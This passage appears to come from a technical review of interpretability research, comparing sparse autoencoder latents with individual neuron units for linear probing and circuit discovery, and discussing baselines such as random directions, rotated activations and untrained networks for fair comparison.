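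The most surprising result is that the latents had no advantage with few examples. Ng proved that a probe with an L1 penalty needs few examples when a handful of coordinates determine the label, so the latents should have had an advantage if they matched the concepts in these tasks. They may match the concepts poorly, or selecting 16 latents out of thousands may be unreliable with few examples.

These results don't show that latents are worse than units, because the ordinary linear probe could use all 3,584 coordinates, while the latent probe could use at most 128. Comparing the best 16 latents with the best 16 units would be a different test. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one earlier study, by Chaudhary and Geiger, in which latents were worse than units at separating different kinds of geographic information.

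Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested an even greater shortage, with one to ten examples of spam or dishonest answers. They combined these with either an equally small number of ordinary examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Using the larger number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

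These averages combine four families of probes, only one of which used latents, so they show the value of extra negative examples rather than of latents. Each latent probe also used 1,024 latents, which is hardly sparse. With a single positive example, the choice of those latents depends on how that one text differs from the average of the others.

Tyagi and Heimersheim point out another weakness of the selection rule, which Kantamneni and colleagues also used. The rule compares raw averages, so it can select a latent with large values over one that separates the classes better. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that correcting for scale helped when a probe used fewer than 32 latents. A low score for a very sparse latent probe may therefore partly reflect the selection rule.

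Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders with more latents active per input gave better probes, while the total number of latents made little difference. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam task, an autoencoder with 262,000 latents did worse than one with 16,384, but it also had fewer latents active per input. Allowing more active latents usually improves the reconstruction, so these results fit the idea that very sparse autoencoders discard some class information.

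### Are circuits smaller when built from latents?

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers often build circuits from autoencoder latents because they expect a circuit of single units to be too large to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject.

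They scored every unit or latent by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, and kept the highest scorers as the circuit $C$. They then held everything else at its average activation. If $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when everything is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also checked the reverse, that holding only the circuit at its average removes the preference.

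The MLP in each layer computes a list of activations with an elementwise nonlinearity, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the output, but Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity makes the activations a privileged basis, which fits the theory of Yamins and Nayebi.

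The units still needed somewhat larger circuits than the latents until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect. With the new method, about 200 units gave almost perfect scores, and the gap between units and latents closed. The old method had evidently ranked the units badly, which is the kind of error Antverg and Belinkov warned about. The new method helped the latents less, but another method could help them more.

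In a separate test, Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, changing the activation of one unit made the model name the state instead of its capital. A single unit can therefore have a clear role, although other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

### What makes a comparison fair?

#### The number of candidates

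A larger dictionary gives a researcher more chances to find a good latent. The best of many latents will look good on the data used to choose it, even if none of them carries class information. The best of many random directions will also lie closer to a direction that does carry class information than the best of a few.

The table gives rough figures for both. The second column is for a hypothetical test of useless independent latents on 100 inputs from two balanced classes. The third gives the true accuracy of the best random direction in the invented 512-unit layer, where a linear probe reaches 99.4%.

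| Candidates | Best useless latent, on the data used to choose it | Best random direction, on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 65% | 64% |
| 16,384 | 70% | 68% |
| 1,048,576 | 74% | 71% |

Testing on fresh inputs removes only the first effect. To account for the second, researchers can compare the latents with an equal number of random directions, preferably ones that vary as much as the latents' directions do.

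The same baseline is useful for judging claims that latents match classes. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) report in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that autoencoders trained without class labels find features aligned with the model's representation of class names such as "France". In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 uniformly random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.065 with a given direction. A much higher cosine would be hard to explain by the size of the dictionary, but accidental alignment is more likely in real activations because they favour some directions.

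The number of candidates also differs in Arora and colleagues' comparison. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 activations inside the MLP but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the activations had an advantage over the outputs. They had no such advantage over the autoencoders, which had 32,768 latents each.

The size of a dictionary can overstate how many latents there are to choose from. In experiments with Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored latents by how much they changed between two versions of a sentence. Most latents were zero in both, so only 10,700 to 31,100 per example could receive a score, compared with 239,616 units inside the model's MLPs.

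#### Equal readouts and the reconstruction error

A probe or circuit should also be allowed the same number of features, $k$, in every basis. Arora and colleagues did this by comparing circuits across a range of sizes. For probes, a study could plot held-out scores against $k$ for units, latents, principal components and random directions, using the same selection rule and classifier for each.

Circuits built from latents raise a further problem that circuits built from units don't, because the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves something out. Researchers usually add the missing part back as an error term so that the model works normally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes this term on the original sentence and then holds it fixed. If the term contains information about the correct answer, the circuit gets that information without using any latents for it. Arora and colleagues instead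 treat the error term as a candidate for the circuit, which at least makes its contribution visible.

#### Rotated activations

A gap between latents and units is hard to interpret without knowing how well randomly rotated axes score. If units score no better than rotated axes, they aren't a special basis, and almost any sensible method might improve on them. If units score far better than rotated axes but below latents, they are already a useful basis, and the latents refine it. Network Dissection found that units had a large advantage over rotated axes in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so units may already be a useful basis that latents refine in similar image networks.

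Researchers could rotate the 14,336 activations inside each MLP and search for circuits along the new axes, undoing the rotation before the next step so that the model's outputs stay the same. Searches along the original and rotated axes would then have the same number of candidates, unlike those in the comparison between MLP activations and outputs.

Retraining an autoencoder on rotated activations tests whether training depends on the basis. Rotation preserves distances, so every autoencoder has an equivalent for the rotated activations, with the same latents and reconstruction error. If the retrained latents separate the classes less well, the difference must come from training. Principal components would be the same directions expressed in the new coordinates. Non-negative factorisation may have no equivalent solution after rotation, because rotation can make activations negative.

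#### Untrained networks

A latent may also separate classes because of patterns in the inputs that even a network with random weights preserves. To test for this, researchers can train the same kind of autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and score its latents on the same labels. Nalagatla ran a similar control on single coordinates, using word categories, and the best coordinates did much worse in models with random weights. The difference between trained and untrained models could be smaller for autoencoder latents, because an untrained model still gives different words different activations, and thousands of latents offer many ways to group them.
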